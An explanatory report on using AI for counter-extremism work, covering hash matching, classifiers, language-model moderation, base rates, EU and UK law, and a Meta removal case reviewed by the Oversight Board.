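# Safety by design and human oversight in AI for counter-extremism and security work

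## What the systems do and what the two safeguards mean

Social media platforms, AI companies, police forces and border agencies use automated systems to counter terrorism and violent extremism. The systems search for propaganda, pick out people who may be preparing violence, check travellers against lists and sort intelligence. The usual reason for using them is the volume of material. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells report in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* that Facebook alone removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022.

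Guidance on such systems repeatedly recommends two safeguards. Safety by design means building safeguards into a system's purpose, technology and procedures before anyone uses it, instead of adding them after harm occurs. Human oversight means that a person can decide, halt or reverse what the system does. In *Artificial Intelligence for Counter Extremism*, Craanen, Allen and Atamuradova (2025) examined 52 publications and drew on five expert roundtables for Hedayah, a counter-extremism centre in the United Arab Emirates. They found safety by design among the most frequent recommendations, and they advise pairing it with a "human-in-the-loop". They also ask for more research on the specific measures that would put safety by design into practice, which is a fair request because it is hard to check whether a system follows the recommendation.

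### Five uses

UNICRI and UNCCT, two United Nations bodies, list six uses of AI in *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), their guide for police in South and South-East Asia. These range from predicting attacks to answering extremist narratives, and they overlap with the five uses below. Most of the five produce a flag, a signal that an item or a person may meet the criteria the system was built to find.

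The simplest use is hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with fingerprints of material already identified. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, lets its member companies share fingerprints, so that one company can recognise a video another has identified, without receiving any user's personal data. According to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025), the shared database reached 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024. Matching proved difficult after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 after people had posted them. More than 800 visibly different versions were circulating, and some users had edited theirs to defeat the matching.

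Matching repeats a judgement a person already made about a file. A platform needs a classifier for new posts, which is a model that scores them by their resemblance to labelled examples. In 2018 Facebook described a classifier that scored posts for support of Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Macdonald and colleagues explain that the company automatically removed posts with very high scores and put other high-scoring posts at the front of the queue for human moderators.

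AI companies have a private version of the same task, which is to screen chatbot conversations for planned violence. Suppose a user asks over several evenings when a particular synagogue is busiest, then how its doors lock, then where to buy a rifle. No single question is strong evidence of a plan, so the system has to score the whole conversation. Craanen and colleagues cite an attack in January 2025 as an early "AI-assisted" case, though the experts they consulted thought terrorists' use of generative AI was still experimental. AI companies have also begun to join the platforms' arrangements. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven new members, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot.

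Border agencies and police use matching systems to find people rather than files. An airline sends passenger names before departure, and a computer compares them with a watchlist. A camera at a station may compare passing faces with photographs of wanted people. The system may flag a traveller who shares a name and birth year with a suspect, and an officer then has to work out whether they are the same person.

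The last use is drafting or summarising intelligence. For example, police seize a phone that holds thousands of messages in three languages, and a language model translates them and writes a two-page summary for an analyst. The model may not flag anything. An error appears as a sentence in the summary, and the analyst may never open the message it came from. GNET's *Harnessing AI for Online P/CVE Efforts* (2025), a commentary from GIFCT's research network, suggests that an image-recognition model could also search seized devices for extremist symbols and link people who hold the same material. It acknowledges that nobody yet uses that model to identify extremist content.

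### Kinds of error and who pays for them

A false positive is an item or person that the system flags but that does not meet the criteria. A false negative is one that meets the criteria but is not flagged. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the system flags, measure how often it avoids these errors. A system that flags only the most blatant propaganda will have high precision but poor recall.

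The threshold is the score above which the system raises a flag. Lowering it usually catches more true cases but also produces more mistaken flags. The number of mistaken flags for each correct one depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items or people screened that truly meet the criteria. Where true cases are very rare, as they are among travellers or chatbot users, mistaken flags can outnumber correct ones even if the system seldom errs.

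Published figures often measure neither precision nor recall. By Facebook's count, its automated tools find roughly 98% of the terrorist material it acts on before a user reports it. This figure compares the tools with users' reports but doesn't show how many removals were mistaken or how much material nobody found.

The harm an error causes depends on whether the decision concerns content or a person. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but an officer cannot undo a wrongful detention, which may make a traveller miss her flight and leave her with a police record for years. Macdonald and colleagues say that identifying individuals on a path to radicalisation is a different task from identifying terrorist content, and an even harder one. In practice the two kinds of decision overlap, because a removed post can bring penalties against its author, and a company may pass what it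 has found to the police. Anyone judging a system therefore needs to know what happens after it flags something.

| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known files | A platform blocks journalism or research that reuses terrorist footage | An edited copy spreads until someone reports it |
| Classifying new posts | A reporter or activist loses a post, and perhaps an account | New propaganda stays online and reaches recruits |
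| Screening chatbot conversations | Staff read a novelist's private drafts, or police visit someone who was only venting | A person planning an attack carries on unnoticed |
| Matching travellers or faces | Officers stop, question or hold the wrong person | A wanted person passes through |
| Summarising intelligence | A misread joke enters a file as a threat and steers an investigation | The summary omits the one message that mattered |

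The two kinds of error affect different people. A false negative may lead to deaths, and the agency that missed the attacker will have to answer for it publicly. False positives are spread among people who often never learn why their post was removed or why an officer stopped them. An operator therefore always has a reason to set the threshold for flagging low. GNET argues that mistaken removals also cause mistrust and indignation, which is plausible, but its commentary includes no measurement of this effect.

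### Where safety by design comes from

Safety by design is older than the internet platforms that now use the phrase. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021) compares eight engineering disciplines, from construction to cyberspace. It describes the approach as focused on the planning and design phases, when engineers ask what could go wrong in intended or unintended use, which components are dangerous and how a different design would avoid the danger. They also ask how to contain the harm if something still goes wrong.

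Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety, brought safety by design to online services. Consultation began in 2018 with four draft principles, listed in the regulator's *Safety by design* outline, and ended with three. The regulator's current statement, *Safety by Design*, names them as service provider responsibility, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner, compares them to the campaign that put seat belts in every car. Each principle comes with concrete steps. Providers should make named people accountable for user safety, set up clear routes for escalating concerns and document their risk assessments. They should also evaluate features before release, tell users what became of their reports, offer appeals and publish enforcement figures every year.

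Safety by design was a change for most platforms. TSPA's *SbD*, an explainer for trust and safety workers, describes content moderation, the review of material after someone has created it, as the industry's dominant solution until recently. It also notes that safety and privacy can conflict. They conflict, for example, when a company reads chatbot conversations to prevent violence.

Howell (2026) raises a serious doubt about the whole approach in her title, *Is safety by design ever feasible in an uncertain world*. Designers cannot foresee everything. Van Gelder and colleagues call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's risks better as it develops but by then have less control over it. This is a reason to doubt any claim to have designed harm out, but a much weaker objection to designing systems so that their mistakes can be corrected. A good part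 of any usable checklist concerns what happens after the system has made a mistake.

The Commissioner's principles also need some adaptation because they mainly protect the users of a service from abuse on it. A counter-extremism system can also harm the people it flags, and people at a border or under a police camera did not choose to use it. Testing before release, documentation and appeal are easy to apply to security work. The Commissioner's steps do not explicitly include a limited purpose or reversible actions, but security work needs both. Six requirements follow, and an outsider can check each one.

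1. The system has a limited purpose. A document states what it looks for, whose data it reads and which decisions it may inform, within whatever limits the law sets. Millar (2026), in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI*, warns that governments turn prevention powers to other ends when political conditions change. He cites no particular case, but a written purpose at least makes such a change visible.
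2. The operator has tested the error rates before launch, on material like that which the system will meet, and separately for each language and group it will affect. Good results on English posts are weak evidence about Urdu ones.
3. The first action after a flag is reversible. A platform can hold a post while someone looks at it, and an officer can compare a passport before anyone misses a plane. Where nobody can undo the action, a flag alone is not enough to justify it.
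4. The reviewer has real authority, which means the time, the language skills and the evidence to judge the case, and the power to reject the flag without penalty.
5. Records show what the system flagged and at what score, who decided, and for what reason.
6. The affected person has a route of appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and a successful appeal cancels the penalties as well as the decision.

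### Where the human stands

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements that give a person very different amounts of control. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must decide before the system's output affects a post or a traveller. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene or reverse the action. Blocking the Christchurch video at upload could hardly have worked any other way, because a team can withdraw a bad fingerprint but cannot approve each block when there are more than a million copies in a day. Review after the fact gives a person even less control, because the action has already taken effect, nobody was watching at the time, and a person looks only if someone appeals or an audit selects the case.

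One system can combine automatic action with human review. Facebook's 2018 classifier removed the highest-scoring posts without review and left others to moderators, so the threshold for automatic removal also determined whose posts a person judged before any removal. A claim that a system "has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which actions that covers. Some laws also require human oversight, but the name of an arrangement does not show how well the person in it performs.

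### One news report from upload to final decision

On 20 January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. The post drew about 300 views. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, describes what happened to the post in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022).

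The problem began before the upload, at the stage where safety by design should apply. Meta banned praise of the Taliban but allowed users to report on the group. Its internal guidance defined praise to include anything that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group, but did not define reporting. A factual account of good news from the Taliban therefore fit both categories. When a user's intent was unclear, Meta's default was to remove the post. Meta also preferred reviewers not to infer intent, because it said this made decisions less subjective and easier to repeat at scale. That aim is reasonable, but newspapers do not usually state that they are reporting, so reviewers would often have to infer it. It is also unclear whether anyone had tested the rule, since Meta gave only a partial answer when the Board asked how accurately reviewers enforced the ban on praise.

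A Facebook user then clicked "report post" but didn't complete the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, which flagged the post and sent it to a human reviewer. Up to this point the system kept a human in the loop, because the flag alone could not remove the post. The same day, an Urdu-speaking reviewer mistakenly judged the post to be praise and removed it. Within hours, Meta had also penalized the page and its administrator, who could not publish new public content for three days and could not broadcast live or advertise for a longer period.

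The newspaper's page had once belonged to a programme that gave certain accounts an extra review before any removal, but a general change to the programme had already ended that safeguard.

The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer reached the same conclusion. This is not very surprising, because the same guidance applied, and a second review adds little when the guidance is at fault. Meta could not explain to the Board why both reviewers had erred, because it required reviewers to choose a category of violation but not to write down a reason.

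The remaining internal safeguard was review after removal. Meta placed the post in a queue for correcting mistaken removals, where software ranks cases by factors such as the topic's sensitivity, the likelihood of error, the expected audience and the author's identity. In mid-2022, the queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, who also had other work. Nobody reviewed the post because it ranked too low.

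Meta re-examined the post only after the Oversight Board selected the case, and found that its own rules allowed it. The company restored the post on 25 February, 36 days after removing it, and cancelled the strikes. The three-day restriction had long expired, and Meta offered no separate appeal against account penalties. In September the Board formally overturned the removal. It told Meta to measure how accurately reviewers apply the exception for reporting and to put more staff on the correction queue. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, the company committed to fully implementing another recommendation, which was to make clear to reviewers that a news report may include positive statements about a banned group.

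## Deciding what the system may be used for

Meta removed the Hyderabad newspaper's post largely because its own rule on praise was unclear from the start. An operator can avoid much of this trouble by making five decisions before anyone builds or buys a system.

Larkspur is a fictional service on which ten million people in the EU and the UK post videos and send private messages. Its managers want to use an AI system to find terrorist content. They have to choose the system's target, which is exactly what it should look for. They also need a legal basis, which for a company means its terms of service and a ground in data protection law, and for a police force usually means a power in statute. They have to work out whom the system will affect, including people who never joined Larkspur but appear in its videos. Then they list the actions a flag permits, such as sending a post for review,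 and the actions that no automated output may trigger alone.

For police, that last list should start with search and arrest. In many countries police need reasonable suspicion before they search or arrest someone. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, cites the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who wrote that AI assessments by themselves "should not be seen as a basis for reasonable suspicion" because they are only probabilistic. For a platform, the equivalents are closing an account and giving a user's name to the police.

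### Why the target is hard to define

In Europe, the firmest basis for deciding what a system should detect is the definition of terrorist content in a 2021 EU regulation. The definition covers material that incites terrorist offences, invites people to take part in a terrorist group, glorifies terrorist acts or gives instructions for making weapons. It exempts material shared for education, journalism, art, research or counter-terrorism, as well as controversial views in public debate.

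Even this definition can be hard to apply. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts for *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), including officials who order removals under the regulation. They had particular trouble with "glorifies". A user who posts an attacker's portrait with a halo has probably glorified the attack, but one who posts the same portrait above a long argument about the attacker's grievances may only have expressed a controversial view. FRA says its interviews do not represent the EU as a whole, but some of these people apply the definition as part of their job, and their difficulty with it suggests that it would be hard to automate.

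Platforms and governments often use the word "borderline" for content that may be hateful or help to radicalise people without clearly breaking the law. The Dutch government commissioned *Blurred Boundaries* (Van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) to study whether such content can be detected reliably without restricting free expression. The study advises against the word "borderline" because no law defines it and each organisation interprets it differently. It uses three categories instead. Terrorist content is content that meets the EU definition. Illegal content breaks some other law, such as the Dutch provisions on hate speech. "Implicit extremist content" spreads hateful narratives that have a concealed meaning and could cause serious harm.

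To see whether the third category was workable, the researchers wrote a codebook with five groups of indicators:

- irony or coded language that conceals the meaning
- references to extremist groups or symbols
- extremist framing of historical or current events
- subtle prompts to act
- presumed intent to cause harm

A post had to show a combination of these, and coders then asked whether it was satire, art, commemoration or a legitimate contribution to debate. They applied the codebook to posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, written around two events in the Netherlands: the Amsterdam riots of November 2024 and the projection of a "White Lives Matter" message onto a bridge. They graded each indicator on how easy it was to use, how much it added and how subjective it was.

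The coders disagreed on some indicators, and much depended on who was speaking and to whom. Van Ginkel and colleagues concluded that a universal, reliable framework is not feasible at present, although frameworks for particular ideologies and countries could improve. The study covered nine accounts, too few to estimate an error rate. The platforms declined to take part, so the study provides little evidence of how well their own indicators work. Still, the coders disagreed even though they were researchers working slowly with a written guide, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn those disagreements.

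The third category is also circular. The study counts content as harmful only if international human rights law does not protect it. A coder therefore has to decide whether a post is protected speech before using a category that was meant to help decide that.

All this favours a narrow target for automated action, but a narrow target misses some harmful content. Extremists deliberately write for the grey zone, and they move further into it as platforms get better at removing blatant material. Ecorys, a consultancy that evaluated the Dutch law implementing the EU regulation, also found that a substantial share of harmful content falls outside the legal definition.

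### The bias in lists of designated groups

One way around the problem is to target named groups. Governments and international bodies publish lists of designated terrorist organisations, which authorities and platforms use to decide what to remove. Some officials told FRA that they can automatically treat material promoting a listed group as terrorist content. The experts from universities and civil society generally saw a benefit in using lists, because they limit how broadly an official can apply the word "terrorist".

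But the lists lean heavily towards jihadist organisations. *Breaking Ground*, Craanen's analysis for the research network VOX-Pol, describes how slowly this has changed. The EU listed its first far-right group, a neo-Nazi organisation called The Base, in July 2024. Britain, Canada and Australia had designated it in 2021, the year Dutch police arrested two of its members over an alleged plot against the prime minister. The EU can list a group only after a national authority has acted against it. At the time of Craanen's analysis, the UN had never listed a far-right group.

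Removals show a similar tilt. According to figures that Europol gave FRA, about 84% of the removal orders sent through its shared platform between July 2023 and March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13% concerned right-wing content. These figures alone do not prove bias, because nobody knows how much of each kind of material is online, and jihadist groups publish a great deal of official propaganda. The interviews are stronger evidence, since about half of the officials with experience of issuing orders said they targeted jihadist content predominantly or exclusively. Some wrongly believed that the regulation covered nothing else. Craanen notes that one of Spain's first two orders concerned a document praising far-right attackers, and the authorities needed no listing to act on it.

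A system that targets a list of designated groups will miss attackers who belong to no organisation, a weakness of designation that Tech Against Terrorism (2023), which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, also points out. It will also wrongly flag people who live in, or write about, places where listed groups operate. FRA gives the example of refugees from Afghanistan and Syria, and considers Muslims and Arabic speakers to be at heightened risk of having their content wrongly removed. Detectors that are less accurate in some languages add to that risk. An operator can reduce these errors by defining the target as conduct, such as incitement, and treating a link to a listed group as one piece of evidence.

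### What the EU AI Act bans, regulates and leaves out

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use. Article 5 bans a few uses, and Annex III lists "high-risk" uses that are lawful but subject to legal duties.

The ban most relevant here covers predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. For example, the Act prohibits a police system that scores residents on their age, district, travel and browsing history to predict who will turn to terrorism. If detectives already have verifiable facts that link a man to a crime, such as a record of him buying bomb ingredients, a system may help them assess his involvement. The word "solely" matters because a force could try to escape the ban by adding one thin fact to a profile. Article 5 also prohibits indiscriminate scraping to build face databases, and the use of biometric data to infer someone's religion or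 political opinions.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting crime from profiling or personality alone | The Act has banned this since 2 February 2025 |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | The Act bans this too, with exceptions that include a genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack |
| Assessing a person's risk of offending on more than profiling | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
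| Assessing the security risk a traveller poses | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring posts on a platform for terrorist content | Absent from the high-risk list, though other EU laws on online content apply |
| Any use exclusively for national security | Outside the Act, including its bans |

The duties for high-risk systems include testing, record-keeping and, under Article 14, human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. Police who buy a risk-assessment tool today therefore have more than a year before those duties apply. EU data protection law already restricts police decisions made by automated means alone.

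The national security exclusion depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who runs it. An intelligence service may rank suspects with software that the Act would forbid the police to use, and the exclusion also covers a private contractor working for that service. If detectives then use the software in a criminal investigation, the Act applies. Much counter-terrorism work lies on the boundary between national security and criminal investigation, so a system's written purpose can determine whether the Act covers it. Privacy International considers the Act's limits on biometric systems full of loopholes.

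### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general AI statute of this kind. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, which treats many law-enforcement uses as "high-impact". An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it and stop any use that fails the requirements. However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. It also does not bind state and local police, who do most American policing and are subject to the Constitution and state laws that vary.

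In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a separate framework for national security agencies. Among other things, it prohibited using AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights. A later president can withdraw such a framework without approval from Congress.

Britain has no general AI statute either, but older law already constrains these systems, so Privacy International goes too far in counting it among the countries where regulation of biometric AI "remains absent". In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. One reason was that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. In effect, the judges found that the force had not defined the system's purpose tightly enough.

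The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since given British police more room to make decisions without human involvement, subject to safeguards. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires British intelligence agencies to get a warrant before they keep and examine bulk datasets about people. The warrant must specify the operational purposes for which staff may examine the dataset, whereas many companies never write down a purpose.

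### Whether to deploy at all

Privacy International argues that some risks of AI in counter-terrorism cannot be adequately mitigated, and that governments should not design or deploy such systems until they have shown that they can comply with human rights law. Much of its argument concerns what happens before a system flags anyone. These systems need large amounts of data, which encourages agencies to collect more. Combining datasets can identify people in supposedly anonymous records, and a system can infer someone's religion from where they go. Better human review does not prevent this intrusion, which occurs even if every later decision about the person is correct.

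Like Millar, the group warns of "function creep", in which a technology spreads beyond its original purpose. A related worry is that the definition of a suspect can change without anyone formally deciding to change it. Privacy International cites press reports that an Israeli military system called Lavender at one stage flagged up to 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets for suspected links to Hamas. The criteria for a link reportedly widened or narrowed with the system's training. Content moderation is very different from military targeting, but its definitions can change in the same way.

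An impact assessment is the usual tool for deciding whether to go ahead. For most high-risk systems, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if that harm occurs. Privacy International also wants the assessment to begin before design, involve affected groups and count the surveillance already in place, since a new tool that is tolerable alone may not be when added to existing ones. It wants governments to publish the result and to cancel the project if no design would comply. The option to cancel is the most important of these additions, because an assessment that can only end in approval with conditions will rarely change the decision.

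Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, takes a similar position but puts more emphasis on regulation. A UN note on his position paper, *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), warns that the real-world effects of many systems remain unproven and that their promoters may overstate the benefits. It calls for an end to exemptions in some AI laws for national security, borders and policing. But Oostrom-Kwok reports in *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters* that Saul would rather strengthen the rules than limit innovation. He asks for specific laws, effective human control, expert regulators and a way for people to complain.

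The two positions are closer than they appear. The UN General Assembly has already affirmed that states must refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The remaining dispute is over which systems cannot comply and who has to prove it.

The opposing case begins with scale. Some officials told FRA that companies handling large amounts of material cannot do without automation. In the eighth review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, member states called for scaling up AI to catch up with terrorists' own use of technology, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) argues that predictive systems are "not inherently wrong" and proposes conditions under which liberal democracies could legitimately use them. Without such tools, officers still have to choose whom to investigate,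 and their hunches are harder to test than a model's scores.

Experts in every group that FRA interviewed agreed that footage like the Christchurch video needs to be taken down quickly. The EU regulation gives platforms one hour to obey any removal order, but officials evidently don't regard all of this material as urgent. They sometimes save up items and send them in batches, and some find a delay of 24 hours acceptable.

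Some evidence suggests that the feared harms have been modest so far. Ecorys found no sign that the Dutch authorities' use of the regulation had led to systematic violations of rights or excessive removal of lawful content. However, nobody had yet filed an objection or appeal, and these are among the main ways of discovering wrongful removals.

Scale and urgency are good reasons to let a machine block a known attack video. They do much less to justify scoring people on their risk of future violence, where the evidence of benefit is weaker and an agency usually has time for a person to examine the facts. An operator can reasonably allow a system to block known attack videos but not to score people.

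### A model purpose statement

Larkspur's managers could put their decisions on one page. The left column below contains the whole statement, and next to each line, the right column gives a misuse that line would forbid.

| Purpose statement | Later misuse it forbids |
|---|---|
| The system looks for public posts that meet the EU's legal definition of terrorist content, whatever their ideology. | A minister asks Larkspur to find posts by "extremist" climate protesters. |
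| A link to a listed group is evidence and never enough by itself. | After a new listing, staff delete every post that names the group, including news reports. |
| We act under our published terms of service. A police request without a legal order gets the same review as any user's report. | An officer phones to have an embarrassing video of an arrest taken down. |
| The system does not read private messages, contacts or locations, and does not infer anyone's religion or politics. | A team uses people's contacts to score them for radicalisation. |
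| We publish error rates for each language and ideology every six months. | Managers report a good overall average while Arabic speakers lose lawful posts. |
| A flag may send a post to a reviewer. The system may block copies of attack footage that staff have already verified. | Managers clear a backlog by deleting everything above a certain score. |
| No flag alone may remove a new post, close an account or send a name to the police. | An engineer connects the score to automatic suspension. |
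| Permission ends after twelve months. Any new target, data source or use needs a new impact assessment, which may end in refusal. | A border agency buys the scores to screen visa applicants. |

The page will restrain Larkspur only if someone outside the team that runs the system has to approve changes to the page. It also deliberately leaves a gap, since the system will not look for a coded meme that draws teenagers towards a neo-Nazi group, which may be lawful. Larkspur's staff would have to deal with such material in other ways, for instance by acting on users' reports under the service's ordinary rules.

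## Choosing a detection method and setting its threshold

Larkspur's purpose statement allows its system to block copies of staff-verified attack footage and send other suspicious posts to a reviewer. Matching is enough to find the copies, but finding the other posts requires a classifier, a language model or a system that tracks how accounts behave. Each of these methods produces different kinds of errors.

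### Matching known files

Exact matching starts when a staff member confirms that a video shows an attack. Software computes an exact hash, a short string of characters, from the file and stores the hash. When a user uploads a file, the software computes its hash and checks it against the stored ones. Two different files almost never share an exact hash, so a match means the files are identical.

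The weakness of exact matching is that it misses altered copies. Macdonald and colleagues note that changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Such alterations are often accidental. ADS Group's *Cyacomb introduces Similarity Matching*, a trade body's announcement of software for finding images of child abuse, explains that hashes change when messaging apps transmit a file. An exact search can therefore miss a picture that someone has only forwarded.

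Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes to an image. In one common version, the software shrinks the image to a small grey square and turns its pattern of light and dark into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Two versions of the same picture produce strings that differ in only a few places. The operator decides how many differences still count as a match, so this method has a threshold too. Allowing more differences catches more cropped or recoloured copies but also matches some unrelated pictures that look alike. Macdonald and colleagues warn that someone could also plant a fingerprint in the database that matches a harmless image, such as a company's logo, so that platforms block the logo.

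A database may need several hashes, or digital fingerprints, for each item. In early 2024, GIFCT's shared database held more than 2.3 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, or between five and six per item, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026).

A hash doesn't show why someone posted a file. A recruiter, a television newsroom and a lawyer collecting evidence of war crimes may all upload the same video, and all three uploads will match. Larkspur can block fewer legitimate posts by keeping its automatic block list short. Full-length footage filmed by an attacker belongs on the list, because few people have a good reason to repost all of it. Matches with other material, such as a group's magazine, should go to a reviewer who can see the caption and the account.

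The missing context matters even more when police search someone's phone. *Edinburgh digital forensics firm announces new counter‑terrorism capabilities* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the forensics company Cyacomb had launched tools for this work. According to LBC's *Radicalised behind closed doors*, the software compares the files on a suspect's device with more than a million items of terrorist propaganda and other material from terrorist groups. The items come from an archive of 3.3 million files spanning three decades, and the developers say that human analysts checked the material used for matching. Cyacomb argues that the software intrudes less than a manual search because it looks only for files already in the collection, and this is a real advantage over having an officer scroll through family photographs.

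These are the developers' claims, and LBC gives no error rates. Even a perfect match shows only that known material is on the device. An academic who studies Islamic State might have thousands of matches, while a man who has written his own attack plan might have none. Officers should therefore treat a match as a reason to ask questions and should not treat an empty result as clearance.

### Scoring new posts with a classifier

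To build a classifier, staff collect thousands of posts, and people who know the subject label each one as terrorist content or not. The developers set some posts aside for testing and use the rest to train the model, which means adjusting it repeatedly until its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible.

Many of a classifier's mistakes come from the way people gathered its training examples. Macdonald and colleagues describe researchers who searched for the titles of Islamic State magazines, a method that leaves out supporters who never mention them. Examples also go out of date. If a militant group held a town when the developers collected their data, the model may treat the town's name as a warning sign years after the group has left. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hate speech dataset in which one person had written 90% of the racist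 tweets, so a model could score well on it by recognising that person's style.

Misreading context is the other common source of error. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services run by OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often reacted to just the name of a group, such as "black". They wrongly flagged posts that argued against hatred and posts in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves. They also missed posts that expressed hatred indirectly. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the others, but all five had these faults.

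The audit concerned hate speech, but a terrorism classifier faces the same difficulty because a newspaper report of a bombing and a group's claim of responsibility may share most of their words. A small platform that buys a detector has to deal with its errors, often with little advice on where to set the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors provide that advice and disclose the limits of their products. Vendors change these services over time, so a buyer should run its own tests instead of relying on a published audit.

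### Asking a language model

A large language model can judge posts without labelled examples. The operator writes the rule in ordinary language and asks the model whether a post breaks it, so the rule is easy to change. The model can also process a long conversation at once, which suits the case of the chatbot user who asked about a synagogue over several evenings.

Kelley and colleagues held workshops with 43 online safety experts, who hoped that generative AI would help detect harmful material at scale but expected attackers to benefit first. Generative AI makes new propaganda easy to produce, and a new image has no stored fingerprint to match.

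The best available test of this approach comes from research on hate speech detection. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a written definition of hate speech and asked it to classify real tweets. The model found most of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. It typically erred by applying the definition too widely.

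The researchers asked GPT-5.1 for a yes or a no, so they had no scores to rank posts by and no threshold to adjust. They also used a setting that lets the model's answers vary, so the same post could get a different verdict on a second try. An operator can ask for a score and choose a setting that reduces this variation, but then has to test whether posts scored at 90 break the rule more often than posts scored at 60. A newer model may distinguish posts that break the rule from those that don't more accurately than GPT-5.1 did.

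### Combining weak signals

Behavioural signals are patterns in what an account does over time, such as unusually heavy posting, the use of unrelated trending hashtags and signs that a banned user has returned under another name. Each is weak evidence. For example, news agencies and football fans also post heavily. Signals drawn from a person's contacts are even riskier, because journalists, researchers and relatives can also have links to extremists.

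GIFCT tested whether combining several weak signals could identify material connected to an attack while the attack was still under way. Staff wrote lists of keywords in four groups: the names and slogans of extremist organisations, expressions of support for their ideology, words for mass violence, and words that suggest something is happening now, such as "breaking". In March and April 2022 they collected 82,440 public posts from social media, news sites, blogs and the dark web. They kept only the posts that contained an extremist term, a violent term and a term suggesting immediacy, which left 1,078.

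Most of those were still irrelevant. Of 511 news reports that contained a white supremacist term, about 18% concerned a white supremacist attack or threat, and most of these covered later arrests and trials. On other websites and apps, only 7% were relevant. The abbreviation AWD can mean the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division, but it usually means all-wheel drive. Car reviews passed the filter if they described a car "bombing" along a road and appeared on a page with breaking news.

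The trial also gave a rough idea of recall. During the same period, GIFCT had alerted its members to ten attacks linked to Islamist extremist groups, and four appeared in the data. Adding conditions could not improve recall, because each extra condition only removes posts, including some relevant ones.

GIFCT described the signals as behavioural and linguistic, but every list consisted of words, so the trial is weak evidence about behaviour itself. The trial also lacked the platforms' internal data, such as an account's age or how many other accounts share its device. A platform could probably build a much better combination of signals, but it would still face the same trade-off, because requiring several signals together reduces false flags but causes more misses.

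### What happens when the target is rare

Precision and recall have simple formulas:

- Precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)
- Recall = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + missed cases)

The British company Faculty, then called ASI Data Science, built a classifier with the UK Home Office to find Islamic State propaganda in audio and video files. Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) reports a recall of 94%. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.005% of innocent files.

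If a site receives five million videos a day and 100 of them are extremist, the classifier flags 94 of those and misses six. It also flags 0.005% of the innocent videos, or about 250. Reviewers therefore receive about 344 videos, of which 94 are extremist, so precision is 94 ÷ 344, or 27%. Nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the classifier flags only one in 20,000 innocent videos.

The 100 extremist videos are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

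| Extremist videos among 5 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 250 | 4% |
| 100 | 94 | 250 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 250 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 250 | 97% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and only the base rate changes. A vendor that tests its product on a collection in which half the videos are extremist can truthfully report a precision above 99%, but a customer with few extremist videos will get much lower precision. As a quick check, if the share of innocent items that the system flags is higher than the base rate, most flags will be wrong, however good the recall.

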